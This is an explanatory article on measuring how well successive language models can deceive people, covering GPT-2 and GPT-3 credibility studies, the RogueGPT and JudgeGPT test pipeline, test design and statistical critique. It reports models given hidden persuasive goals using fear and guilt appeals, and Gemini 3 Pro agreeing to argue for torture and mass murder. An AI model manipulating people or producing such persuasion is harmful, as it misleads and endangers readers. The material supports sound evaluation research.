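# Measuring how well language models can deceive people, and how the threat changes from one version to the next

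## What deceptive potential is and why versions are compared

Deceptive potential is the extent to which a language model's output can, under stated conditions, lead people to believe false things or do things they would otherwise avoid. A language model is a program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and then writes new text in reply to an instruction, called a prompt. The new text may be a news story, an email or one side of a long conversation, and some readers will think a person wrote it, believe it or follow its recommendations. Researchers have measured these effects since at least 2019.

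Testers who receive a new model need to know whether it can deceive people better than the last one, and by how much. Developers now face a version of this question at release. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists harmful manipulation among four domains of possible severe risk, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses it alongside weapons-related knowledge and cybersecurity. In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) described an exploratory threshold for models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically, possibly causing severe harm. Such a threshold is of little use unless testers can measure successive models on the same scale. A single score means little by itself, since nobody knows in advance how much deception 6.9 out of 10 represents. A rise from one model to the next is easier to interpret if nothing else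 in the test has changed.

### Three outcomes under one name

A test of deceptive potential could measure any of three outcomes. First, readers may fail to notice that a machine wrote the text; the text's detectability is how well they can tell. Second, they may come to believe something false. Third, they may act on what they read, for example by clicking a link or sending money.

A text can produce one of these outcomes without the others. Suppose a local newspaper publishes a model's report of a council vote, with correct figures, and no reader suspects that a machine wrote it. The article is as hard to detect as any text can be, yet it gives nobody a false belief about the vote. The computer scientists Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) make the same point in *Can Humans Tell?* about a machine paraphrase of a true story, which a simple real-or-fake quiz would count as misinformation. Similarly,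 a model that argues for a sugar tax with accurate figures may have a large persuasive effect (the average shift in belief or attitude compared with people who did not receive the argument) without deceiving anyone. And a customer who knows that a machine writes her bank's payment alerts may still believe a false one and pay it.

Experiments also show that beliefs can change without a matching change in action. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) had 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India either talk with Google's Gemini 3 Pro or read static information cards, and recorded beliefs and actions separately. In the health supplement part of the study, belief outcomes differed significantly between the conditions, but the two measures of action did not. Indian participants were more willing than the others to commit themselves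 or their money on health and policy questions, although their existing beliefs strengthened less. A tester therefore cannot use a belief score in place of an action score.

In ordinary use, the word "deception" implies an intention. Akbulut and colleagues define persuasion as any attempt to change what someone believes or does, manipulation as persuasion that bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, and deception as manipulation that deliberately causes false beliefs. Two surveys define deception by its effects, which avoids the hard question of whether a language model does anything deliberately. *AI Deception* (2023) defines it as the systematic production of false beliefs as a means to some outcome other than the truth, and does not require that the system literally have beliefs or goals. *AI Deception* (2025) adds that the false belief must lead to actions that benefit the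 AI system.

That last condition does not fit language models. When a fraudster has a model write a letter to a pensioner, the fraudster, not the model, intends the deception and benefits from it. Deceptive potential concerns the effects, regardless of who benefits.

A measurement of deceptive potential also has to specify the prompt, the readers, the topic and the length of contact. The Akbulut study shows how much these conditions matter. The same model had the most influence in conversations about investment and the least in those about health, and outcomes differed significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons between Indian participants and those in one of the other two countries.

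### Capability, propensity and versions

Capability is what a model can do when asked and prompted well, and elicitation is the prompting and other effort that brings out its best performance. Propensity is what the model tends to do, or agrees to do. Akbulut and colleagues gave the model a hidden persuasive goal in two ways. When the prompt also told it to use manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear or guilt, 30.3% of its replies in the policy conversations contained at least one. When the prompt gave the goal without those techniques and told the model not to deceive the participant, the figure was 8.8%. Both prompts changed people's beliefs about policy more than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two. The number of manipulative attempts is therefore a poor guide to how often they succeed.

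The distinction between willingness and ability matters even more when a tester compares successive models. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, a test by the research organisation FAR.AI, recorded how often models agreed to argue for plainly harmful things such as torture and mass murder. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed in 35% of cases, and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, agreed in almost all. The rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 were near zero. Because these figures measure only willingness, they do not show that Gemini 3 Pro argues more convincingly than its predecessor, or that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 would argue badly if someone found a way around their refusals.

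A version is one fixed, dated release of a model, and a generation is a developer's new main release, which may have several versions. For example, Google DeepMind released two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled 03-25 and 05-06, and later renamed the earlier one to tell them apart. If a study records only "Gemini 2.5 Pro", readers cannot tell which version it tested.

Threat escalation is a rise, over successive versions of a model, in the harm a given actor could do by using it to deceive people. The definition includes the actor because the same improvement helps some actors more than others. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, sorted malicious users into tiers, from curious amateurs with few resources, through people able to build a spam tool, to state-sponsored groups with long-term plans. A more fluent model may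 greatly help a lone swindler writing in a foreign language but add little for a group that already employs fluent writers. Deceptive potential can therefore rise without much escalation for some actors.

Readers need three terms to follow the comparisons. A control group is a set of participants who go through the same study without the treatment being tested, as the people who read information cards did, so that the tester can subtract whatever would have happened anyway. A percentage point is the difference between two percentages, so a move from 40% to 44% is a rise of 4 percentage points, but a relative increase of 10%. A 95% confidence interval is a range around an estimate that shows the sampling uncertainty. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated the range each time, about 95 in 100 ranges would contain the true value. Fewer participants mean a wider range. If one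 version scores 60% and the next 63%, each give or take 4 points, the tester has no good reason to call the newer one better.

### The first comparisons: GPT-2 and GPT-3

Early studies compared different sizes of the same model, which is simpler than comparing versions. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 in four sizes, from 124 million to about 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The company worried that people would use the model to fabricate news, impersonate others in email and automate abuse on social media. It published the smallest size immediately and the others in May, August and November. Solaiman and colleagues describe how OpenAI used the delay to study the risks with outside partners.

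Two of those partners, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, tested the three larger sizes. Each model wrote stories continuing from the first sentence of a New York Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. Software removed stray advertisements, but nobody picked the best stories. For each model, about 200 people each read a different story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. The researchers turned these ratings into a credibility score from 1 to 10. The interim mean scores were 6.07 for the model with 355 million parameters, 6.72 for the one with 774 million and 6.91 for the largest.

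The difference between the two largest models was not statistically significant, and OpenAI wrote that the results made it "more inclined to release" the largest one. This is an early case of a release decision that rested partly on a comparison of deceptive ability. But Kreps and McCain expected the difference to become significant with more respondents, so the result from 200 readers per model did not rule out a rise.

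The full study, *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020), also shows that the outcomes can differ. (Brundage worked at OpenAI.) Readers were largely unable to tell machine-written stories from human ones, but reading the stories did little to change their views on policy. In the interim survey, a number of readers doubted the facts and suspected "fake news", but none indicated that the story had no human author.

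An earlier experiment in the same study is harder to interpret as a comparison of model sizes. According to the methods *Appendix* (2020), the researchers ran it in stages over the summer of 2019, used two-sentence prompts in the first stage and a mixture of one- and two-sentence prompts in the next, and removed the least credible stories by hand. Removing them was reasonable, since a propagandist would also discard gibberish, but a gap between two sizes could come from the prompts or from the person choosing the stories. The October experiment used a single opening sentence as its prompt, cleaned the output automatically, and tested all three sizes within two days.

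*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the next generation, GPT-3, tested more directly whether people could detect machine-written text. The researchers took 25 headlines and subtitles from newser.com and had models of eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, write articles of about 200 words for them. Each model first saw three real news articles as examples. For each model, about 80 people in the United States read each headline with either the real article or the model's, and judged whether a human or a machine wrote it on a five-step scale with "I don't know" in the middle. Accuracy is the share of correct answers, excluding "I don't know" responses, and guessing would give 50%. The researchers also ran the same quiz with a deliberately bad model to check that participants were paying attention.

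| Model, from smallest to largest | Readers' accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately bad model | 86% | 83–90% |
| GPT-3 Small (125 million) | 76% | 72–80% |
| GPT-3 Medium | 61% | 58–65% |
| GPT-3 Large | 68% | 64–72% |
| GPT-3 XL | 62% | 59–65% |
| GPT-3 2.7 billion | 62% | 58–65% |
| GPT-3 6.7 billion | 60% | 56–63% |
| GPT-3 13 billion | 55% | 52–58% |
| GPT-3 175 billion | 52% | 49–54% |

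Accuracy fell by 24 percentage points from the smallest model to the largest. The interval for the largest includes 50%, so people reading its articles may have done no better than guessing. The overall trend is convincing but uneven, and a tester who had compared only Medium with Large would have concluded that the larger model was easier to spot. Testers usually have only two neighbouring models to compare at a release, so their results can misrepresent the overall trend. The particular articles may partly explain the unevenness, since accuracy on the largest model's articles ranged from 12% on the most deceptive to 61% on the most obvious.

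The GPT-3 result also left this kind of quiz with little room to register further improvement, because scores were already near their limit. This is called a ceiling effect. Accuracy was again 52% on articles of about 500 words. Brown and colleagues note that accuracy could in principle drop below 50% if a model's articles consistently impressed readers more than human ones did. The quiz would then be measuring something other than whether readers can tell the two apart.

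These two studies don't establish how much more deceptive GPT-3 was than GPT-2. One measured credibility on a scale of 1 to 10, and the other measured guesses about authorship. They also used different stories, prompts and readers. The comparisons within each study were fairly well controlled, because the models belonged to one family and differed mainly in size.

### The proposal for a standard measure

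*Industrialized Deception* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, January 2026) proposes a pipeline that uses two programs. RogueGPT generates news fragments under recorded settings, and JudgeGPT collects people's ratings of them. According to the paper, the pipeline gives researchers a standardised way to measure "Deceptive Potential" and lets them quantify how the threat escalates as models evolve.

That claim takes up one sentence, and the paper gives no formula for either quantity. Its only formula, Stimulus = f(M, T, S, F), means that the text a participant sees depends on the model, the temperature (a setting for how random the wording is), the style and the format. The formula describes the test's inputs but not how to turn the resulting ratings into a score.

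The omission matters because someone has to choose how to combine the ratings. In JudgeGPT, people rate how believable a fragment is and, separately, whether a human or a machine wrote it (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026, *Eroding the Truth-Default*). The council-vote example shows why it is sensible to keep the two apart. Suppose that false stories from model A score 70 out of 100 for seeming human and 40 for believability, while those from model B score 50 and 60. With equal weights, the models tie at 55. Doubling the weight on authorship puts A ahead by 60 to 53, while doubling the weight on believability puts B ahead by 57 to 50. Whether the step from A to B counts as escalation therefore depends on the weights, which the proposal does not specify.

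Believability arguably deserves the most weight. Readers in *Can Humans Tell?* could not reliably distinguish machine text from human text for any of six models, so a score that relies on readers mistaking machine text for human text has little room left to rise. But even a believability rating covers only part of the full definition. It records how believable a reader finds a false story, but not what the reader believed beforehand or would do afterward. An estimate of threat escalation would also have to name an actor and a harm.

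## Building a test that can be rerun on each new model

Once testers have decided which outcome to measure, they need a way to produce texts and collect ratings that they can repeat for each new version. Loth and colleagues divide this work between their two programs. RogueGPT fills a prompt template with a style, a format, a language and a seed phrase (a few words that set the topic), sends the prompt to a model and saves the reply in a database. JudgeGPT shows readers texts from that database in random order and saves each rating with the text's identifier. An analyst can then look up which model wrote each text and compare ratings across models.

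The project's documentation, *RogueGPT*, describes a collection of 2,663 tweets, headlines and short articles in English, French, German and Spanish, covering 37 model configurations from 10 developers. A tester can add a new model by entering its name in a configuration file. Making the new model's scores comparable with the old ones takes more work.

### The stimulus formula

Loth and colleagues give the formula Stimulus = f(M, T, S, F), where M is the model, T the temperature, S the style (that of the BBC or Fox News, for example) and F the format. To compare two versions, a tester changes only M, so any difference in the ratings should come from the model.

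That reasoning holds only if nothing else affects the text. Language and topic both vary in RogueGPT, but neither appears in the formula. Prompt wording is missing too, although Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Interrupting the Chain*, report varying their prompts systematically. The formula also has no term for chance. A function returns one result for one set of inputs, whereas a language model chooses its words partly at random and can write a different article each time. Finally, the formula stops at the text, and the same article may convince one reader and not another. A fuller description needs two lines:

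Text = f(model, settings, style, format, language, topic, prompt, chance)

Rating = g(text, reader, circumstances of reading)

For a fair comparison of two model versions, everything that affects the result other than the model must either stay the same or vary at random in the same way for both.

### Choosing the versions

A tester can request a model by a snapshot name, which always refers to the same release, or by an alias, which the developer can redirect to another release. The snapshot name for Claude Sonnet 4.5, claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, includes the release date. The name gpt-5.6 is an alias that OpenAI routes to a model called gpt-5.6-sol.

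Many people use whatever model currently stands behind a product name, so repeated tests under that name track what the public is exposed to. But if the developer redirects the name to a different model between two tests, the tester may attribute the change in scores to the wrong cause. Dated snapshots are better for comparing versions. RogueGPT's list contains both kinds of name, with a date for one release of GPT-4o and none for GPT-4.1. Where a developer offers no dated name, the tester should save the date of the request, the platform and any model name returned with the reply.

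### Generating comparable texts

Results are easy to compare when every version writes about the same topics in every round. Over time, though, readers learn how a news story ended, and a newer model's training data may include the story or even the published test. New topics avoid both problems but may be easier or harder to lie about than the old ones. A reasonable compromise is to replace half the topics each round and have the older versions write about the new topics as well.

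The tester must also decide whether to supply the false claim or let the model invent one. Inventing a plausible falsehood is part of deceptive ability, but if two versions choose different claims, readers may be reacting to the claims rather than the writing. Tan describes a similar difficulty in *Generating News with Large Language Models*, where experiments on how the news portrays scientists need several versions of one article that differ only in controlled respects. When comparing models, it is safer to give each one the same claim and background facts.

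Chance makes it unwise to judge a version by a single text. In the GPT-3 study, some of the largest model's articles fooled far more readers than others. The benefit of using more texts is easy to calculate. If a version writes k texts and readers give N ratings in total, each from a different reader, the standard error of its average score (the typical distance between the estimate and the true value) is roughly

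√(σ²ₜ / k + σ²ᵣ / N)

where σₜ is the spread in quality between texts and σᵣ the spread between readers of the same text. Suppose these are 12 and 25 points on a 100-point scale, and the tester can afford 300 ratings. If all 300 readers rate one text, the standard error is about 12 points. If 10 readers rate each of 30 texts, it falls to 2.6 points at the same cost in readers. More readers cannot make up for having too few texts.

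RogueGPT produces single texts, which testers can check before participants read them and show to new readers years later. Conversations, like those in the Akbulut study, come closer to how a swindler or a persuasive chatbot might try to influence someone. But the model has to write its replies while the participant waits, so nobody can check them in advance and no two participants have the same conversation. The tester then has to assign people at random to a model version instead of to a text, and save the whole exchange. Single texts suit a test that a team must repeat often on a small budget, but a team that wants to make a claim about the risk from chatbots needs to test conversations.

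### Temperature and effort

The formula assumes the tester can set the temperature, which is no longer true of many current commercial models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting unless reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a problem before answering, is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer "none", so users cannot set their temperature. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells developers to omit temperature, and some values produce an error. Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* strongly recommended leaving temperature at its default of 1.0.

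OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many developers' models, ignores a temperature setting for Claude 5 Sonnet instead of returning an error, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. A tester's database could then show a temperature of 0.2 for a text that the model wrote at its default temperature.

Effort now matters more than temperature for many of these models, and its default can change from one model to the next. Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium effort and Claude Fable 5.2 to high. Anthropic warns that a request that omits the setting will succeed on both, and that the change will show only in cost, speed and results. A tester who omits it could mistake the extra effort for an improvement in the model. Setting the same level for both helps, although "high" may mean different amounts of computation in different models. Running each version at its default level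 and again at its highest would cover both casual and determined users.

### Counting refusals

A model may decline to write a false story, and the tester has to decide how that counts. The choice can reverse the result, as in this invented example:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests accepted | 50 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Average shift in belief from accepted requests | 10 points | 8 points |
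| Score if a refusal counts as zero effect | 5 points | 7.2 points |
| Score if a refusal counts as missing | 10 points | 8 points |

Counting refusals as zero gives the average effect of one request, which is close to what a lazy or unskilled user would get. Version B is more dangerous by this measure. Leaving refusals out shows how persuasive the texts are once someone has obtained them, which makes version A the more dangerous one. But one version's second figure may come from an easier set of topics, since models probably refuse the most harmful requests first. The tester should therefore also compare the versions on the topics that both accepted.

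It is best to report willingness as a separate score alongside the other two figures. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute and Oxford University took this approach in a study of 13 models, as described by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. They measured how far the models cooperated with requests to support a disinformation operation, and separately how well people identified the resulting texts. A combined score could hide changes in willingness such as the drastic change in refusal rates that FAR.AI found between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro.

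RogueGPT's published list of database fields doesn't include one for refusals, so a second team could not tell whether a model declined a topic or nobody tried it. Testers also need a rule for partial refusals, such as when a model attaches a warning to the story or corrects the false claim without saying so.

The count is harder to interpret if the service switches models. Anthropic lets users automatically send a request that Claude Fable 5.2 declines to Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5. With that option on, a tester could record an older model's story as the new model's. The tester should switch the option off or record which model answered.

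### Keeping records, and the claim of determinism

Loth and colleagues call RogueGPT a "deterministic generation engine" that addresses the problem of reproducibility. A deterministic process gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. RogueGPT may well assemble the same prompt from the same template each time, but the model can still respond with different text. Setting the temperature to 0 makes a model favour its most likely next word, but according to the developers' guide *Opus 4.7 Breaking Changes, Bedrock GA & Vision Guide* (2026), Anthropic states that this setting never guaranteed identical outputs.

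Saved records let a later team find the exact words that readers saw and learn how they were produced, in as much detail as the first team saved. Loth and colleagues write that RogueGPT stores the full context, including system prompts and generation parameters, and Loth, in *JudgeGPT & RogueGPT*, lists "model, parameters, seed". The field list in the *RogueGPT* documentation is shorter. It requires the text, its origin, its language, whether it is fake and, for machine texts, the model, but only recommends saving the prompt. It has no field for temperature or for a random seed, the number that some systems use to make chance choices repeatable. "Seed" in Loth's description may mean the seed phrase, which Loth and colleagues include in their description of the database. The automatic date records when the text entered the database, which may be later than when the model wrote it.

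Readers' answers need to be recorded with the same care. On the authorship scale in *Eroding the Truth-Default*, 0 means "definitely human", but on the scale Loth and colleagues describe in *Can Humans Tell?*, it means "certainly machine". The *JudgeGPT* documentation describes seven-point scales. A team that combined these data without checking the scales could mistake a rise for a fall. *Eroding the Truth-Default* also lists 0.5 as the value for "no choice", which an analyst could confuse with a deliberate middle answer. It would be safer to leave the field empty when a reader makes no choice.

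Good records matter most after a developer withdraws a model. Testers can still show the saved texts to new readers, but they can no longer use the old model to write about new topics or hold new conversations. Google announced in its *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* that it had shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 9 March 2026, and it directed users to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. It scheduled the removal from its cloud platform for 26 March, so for a time the model's availability depended on the platform.

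Testers can generate a reserve of texts on spare topics while the model is still available. They can also include in the test an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, and keep a copy. RogueGPT already covers several such models, including Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B.

### Adding human texts and assigning readers

Human-written texts give the ratings a point of reference. RogueGPT's collection has 222, of which 164 are the opening paragraphs of articles from outlets such as the BBC, Reuters and Le Monde. The other 58 come from websites with very low scores in a credibility database that Loth and colleagues built. Because this rule judges the website rather than the article, a true story on an unreliable site could enter the collection as fake unless someone checks it.

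The share of human texts also matters. In *Can Humans Tell?*, about 98% of the texts came from machines, because Loth and colleagues mainly wanted to compare models with one another. If readers saw the texts in that proportion, only about 46 of the 2,318 judgments concerned human writing. A stronger design would start from published stories, true and false, and have each model version write about the same claims at the same length, so that differences in topic and length wouldn't skew the comparison. The same human texts could be reused in each round.

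Assigning readers at random keeps one version from getting the more gullible ones. Loth and colleagues gave each participant texts by several models, in random order, and balanced the models across participants. This design needs fewer people than giving each version its own group, because differences between readers largely cancel out. But one text can affect how people read the next. Participants' accuracy also declined after about 30 texts, so sessions should be much shorter than that.

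JudgeGPT increases this carry-over by design. After each answer, it tells the reader whether a human or a machine wrote the text and, if a machine, which model. The *JudgeGPT* documentation presents this feedback as a way to keep people interested and build their resistance to misinformation. In a repeated test it is a problem, because readers learn from the mix of models in the collection, and that mix changes with every addition. Participants can also send friends a link challenging them to rate the same texts. This recruits volunteers cheaply, but the friends do not receive a random selection of texts, and the kind of person who joins may differ between rounds, so testers should analyse these participants separately.

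### Consent, debriefing and release

Participants in JudgeGPT give informed consent before they start. Readers who know exactly which lies to expect will not fall for them, so a consent form can say that some texts may be false or machine-written and leave the details until afterward. It should also list the data that the researchers keep. Loth and colleagues store age, gender, education, political views, location derived from the IP address, screen resolution and browser details, which together might identify someone. A team should collect only the data its analysis needs.

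Debriefing means telling participants afterward what the study did and correcting any falsehoods it showed them. JudgeGPT's immediate feedback partly does this, even for people who leave early, but its documentation doesn't describe a full debriefing at the end. Moving all the feedback to the end would give cleaner data, but anyone who closed the page halfway through would miss the corrections. An exit button that opens the corrections, and a follow-up message to people who don't use it, would reduce that risk.

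Loth and colleagues publish their code openly but restrict the texts and ratings to academic researchers who apply through the data archive Zenodo. The terms require ethical review and forbid redistribution. Restricted access makes the results harder for outsiders to check, but it keeps a ready-made stock of false stories out of circulation. It also makes the test material less likely to end up in the training data of models the team wants to test next.

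### A specification for a second team

The numbers below are starting values that a pilot study should adjust. If 400 readers each rate 12 texts and no model refuses, each of the three models receives 1,200 ratings, as do the human writers as a group. That gives 10 ratings per machine text and 30 per human text.

| Step | What to do | What to save |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | Test the new version, its predecessor and one open-weight model | Exact name, platform, request date, model name in the reply |
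| Topics | Choose 40 published stories, half true and half false, and fact-check each one; from the second round on, replace half | Claim, source, result of the fact-check, round of first use |
| Generation | Request three texts per story from each model, with one template and the same background facts | Full prompt, language, style, format, every output including rejects |
| Settings | Set effort explicitly; leave temperature alone where the model does not support it | Effort, temperature or "not available", random seed if any |
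| Refusals | Do not replace refused texts; switch off automatic transfer to another model | Each refusal or half-refusal, its stated reason, number of attempts |
| Reserve | Generate texts on 20 spare stories before a model disappears | The same details as for the main texts, and the withdrawal date |
| Human texts | Use the 40 original stories, cut to the length of the machine texts | Outlet, address, date, all edits |
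| Readers | Give each reader three texts per model and three human ones, in random order, with no story twice | Recruitment method, assignment, order, early exits |
| Answers | Keep the questions and scales identical in every round; give no feedback until the end | Text and reader identifiers, rating, scale direction, response time; leave unanswered items empty |
| Consent | Warn of possible false or machine-written texts; get ethical approval first | Version of the consent form, only the personal data the analysis needs |
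| Debriefing | Correct every false story at the end or on exit | Who received the corrections |
| Release | Publish code, settings and summary scores; share texts and disinformation prompts only on application | Access requests and terms of use |

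## Measuring whether readers can tell

Readers judge whether a person or a machine wrote each text, and the obvious score is the percentage they get right. That percentage can differ between studies even if the model and the readers' skill stay the same.

### Separating skill from habit

JudgeGPT has readers move a slider between "human" (0) and "machine" (1), which gives finer answers than a choice between the two. Loth and colleagues average the positions for each model. The slider captures how sure people are, but its average is hard to interpret because a mean of 0.5 could come from readers who are all unsure or from readers who are confident but divided. A model's mean is also of little use without the same readers' mean for human texts. A model that scores 0.46 is rated as human as the BBC if readers also place real BBC stories at 0.46, but less human if they place those stories at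 0.20.

Both scores mix skill with habit. Some people answer "machine" whenever they are in doubt, so they catch many machine texts and wrongly accuse many human writers. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates skill from habit by comparing two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of machine texts that readers call "machine". The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of human texts that they call "machine". Then

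d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve (50% becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.52 and 30% becomes −0.52). The sensitivity, d′ or "d-prime", measures skill. It is zero when readers call human and machine texts "machine" equally often, and it grows as the two rates move apart. The criterion, c, measures habit. It is negative for people who lean toward "machine" and positive for people who lean toward "human".

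Suppose two groups of readers each recognise 70% of machine texts:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Machine texts called "machine" | 70% | 70% |
| Human texts called "machine" | 70% | 30% |
| Accuracy if half the texts are from machines | 50% | 70% |
| Accuracy if 98% of the texts are from machines | 69% | 70% |
| d′ | 0 | 1.05 |
| c | −0.52 | 0 |

Group A has no skill at spotting machine texts, since its members answer "machine" 70% of the time whatever they read. A tester who showed only machine texts could not tell the groups apart, and adding a few human texts would barely help.

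The mix of texts can also change how readily people answer "machine". *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which applies signal detection to people checking AI-assisted work, gives a formula for how strong the evidence should be before a reader chooses one answer over the other. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, this depends only on how common each kind of text is. In a collection that is 98% machine-written, a reader should answer "machine" unless the clues in a text are at least 49 times as common in human writing as in machine writing. A reader who worked this out could score about 98% by always answering "machine", even if they couldn't tell the texts apart.

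A reader with a perfect hit rate would get an infinite d′, so analysts usually add half a hit to the count and one text to the total. With that correction, a reader who judges 30 machine texts and 30 human texts correctly scores about 4.3. The tester also needs a rule for people who don't know. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of people guessing which of their teammates were AI, leaves "not sure" answers out of d′ and reports them separately. JudgeGPT's rule is riskier, because Loth and colleagues, in *Interrupting the Chain*, count any score of 0.5 or more as "machine", and 0.5 is also the placeholder for no choice. Unless they removed such cases first, a reader who never touched the slider would get credit for spotting a machine text.

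### JudgeGPT's results

Loth and colleagues have published results from JudgeGPT in three papers. *Eroding the Truth-Default* covers 918 judgments by 154 people, *Interrupting the Chain* covers 2,438 judgments by 504 people, and *Can Humans Tell?* covers 2,318 judgments by 1,054 people. Participants rated each text's authorship and believability, and their own knowledge of its topic. The table gives the mean authorship ratings, where a lower number means readers found the text more human.

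| Model | Mean in the 918 judgments | Mean in the 2,438 judgments | 95% confidence interval (later mean) | Judgments (later mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.548 | 0.463 | 0.430–0.495 | 324 |
| GPT-4 | 0.200 | not reported | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.468 | 0.498 | 0.464–0.531 | 343 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.442 | 0.519 | 0.489–0.548 | 477 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.526 | 0.531 | 0.505–0.558 | 532 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.580 | 0.543 | 0.501–0.585 | 147 |
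| Gemma 7B | 0.499 | 0.545 | 0.517–0.572 | 532 |

These figures do not show that newer versions are harder to tell from people. The models come from five developers and differ in size as well as age, so most of the comparisons are not between versions of the same model. OpenAI's models do form a succession, but in the larger dataset readers found the newer GPT-4o slightly more machine-like than GPT-3.5. The difference is 0.035, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.01 to 0.08, so it could easily be chance. In the smaller dataset, which stopped at 918 judgments, readers found GPT-4o more human-like by 0.08, so whether a tester reported a rise or a slight fall in human-likeness would have depended on when they stopped collecting judgments.

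Loth and colleagues concluded from GPT-4's score of 0.200 that it writes more human-like text than any other model they tested, but they did not report how many judgments the score was based on. *Interrupting the Chain* lists GPT-4 among its models but omits it from the table of results. The six models in that table account for 2,355 of the 2,438 judgments, which leaves at most 83 for GPT-4 and all the human writers together. If the larger dataset includes the smaller one, GPT-4's score is based on very few judgments.

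Loth and colleagues also report that readers recognised 58.6% of false machine-generated stories as machine-written, but only 44.6% of true ones. They suggest that truthful machine text is especially hard to identify. The same pattern could arise if readers tend to call stories they doubt machine-written, whoever wrote them. Checking this would require knowing how often readers mistook true and false human stories for machine-written ones, and the collection has too few human texts to estimate those rates well.

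### Checking the statistics

*Can Humans Tell?*, by Loth and colleagues, mainly claims that people cannot distinguish machine text from human text. It bases this claim on a test that found no significant difference between the average ratings of the two. That result is informative only if the test could have detected a difference large enough to matter.

The confidence intervals in the table imply that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.31, slightly more than if readers had placed the slider at random. Human texts received only about 46 of the judgments and machine texts the other 2,272, so the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

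0.31 × √(1/46 + 1/2,272) ≈ 0.046

An observed difference had to exceed about 0.09 to be significant, and a real difference had to be about 0.13 for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The most and least human-like models in the table differ by only 0.08, so the study could have missed a difference between people and models larger than any it found between models.

The reported effect size makes the result look more precise than it is. Loth and colleagues put the difference at 0.04 standard deviations, which matches a common shortcut formula that assumes groups of equal size. But the groups had 46 and 2,272 judgments, and with those sizes the same test result implies a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations, plus or minus roughly 0.29. Loth and colleagues say the result also holds for the human texts alone, but that analysis includes no more human texts than the full one.

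The reported number of participants also doesn't match the size of the dataset. According to the paper, each of the 1,054 participants rated between 5 and 87 texts, which would require at least 5,270 judgments. The reported median of 12 texts per person raises that minimum to almost 9,000, but the dataset has only 2,318. Perhaps the 1,054 includes everyone who registered, even people who rated few texts or none.

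The comparison between models has a similar problem. Loth and colleagues report F(5, 2349) = 1.92, p = .09, and conclude that no model is harder to detect than another. F compares the variation between the models' averages with what chance alone would produce, and p is the probability of an F at least that large if the models did not really differ. The numbers in brackets correspond to 2,355 judgments, which is more than the paper's whole dataset and exactly the total in the table from *Interrupting the Chain*. Recomputing the test from that table gives F ≈ 3.4 and p ≈ .004. Rounding cannot explain the difference, because individual ratings would need a standard deviation of 0.42 instead of 0.31 to bring F down to 1.92.

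This recalculation treats every judgment as independent, although most people gave several, so the exact p-value is uncertain. But the published averages suggest that readers reacted differently to different models. Nearly all of that difference comes from GPT-3.5, which readers found the most human. Without it, F falls to about 1.3 and the other five models do not differ significantly.

The papers also differ on who detects machine text best. *Eroding the Truth-Default* and *Can Humans Tell?* both report a correlation of .35 between people's familiarity with fake news and their accuracy on authorship. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.) In *Interrupting the Chain*, the correlations with accuracy are all below .12, but familiarity has a correlation of .20 with a tendency to rate texts as machine-written. That tendency may explain part of the disagreement,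 because a suspicious reader will score well without any skill when nearly every text comes from a machine. The first two papers also report identical correlations of .35, .29 and −.10 for authorship, truthfulness and political views, which is odd because their datasets differ so much in size. The later paper's figures may come from the earlier one.

Findings also conflict on whether readers improve with practice. In *Can Humans Tell?*, accuracy improves over the first 15 to 20 texts. But JudgeGPT's feedback almost always gives "machine" as the answer, so people may have learned that most of the texts were machine-written rather than how to tell the two kinds apart. *Interrupting the Chain* finds that accuracy on authorship stays at about 56%. *Eroding the Truth-Default* describes a fall in the authorship score early in the session as a sign of learning, but a lower score on its scale means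 "human", which was usually the wrong answer.

None of this shows that readers can tell. The JudgeGPT data are too unbalanced to settle the question, but collecting more balanced data would fix that with little extra effort. Spreading 1,200 judgments over 40 human texts, as specified above, would roughly halve the smallest difference that would be statistically significant.

### When readers are already guessing

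A balanced test can still run into the ceiling effect that appeared with GPT-3. Readers who find no evidence can only guess, so if they score 50% on one model, they will probably also score 50% on a successor that imitates people much better. The tester might then report that nothing had changed. Tests with short texts reached this limit early. *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle* cites an experiment with stories, news articles and recipes in which accuracy fell from 58% for GPT-2 to 50% for GPT-3.

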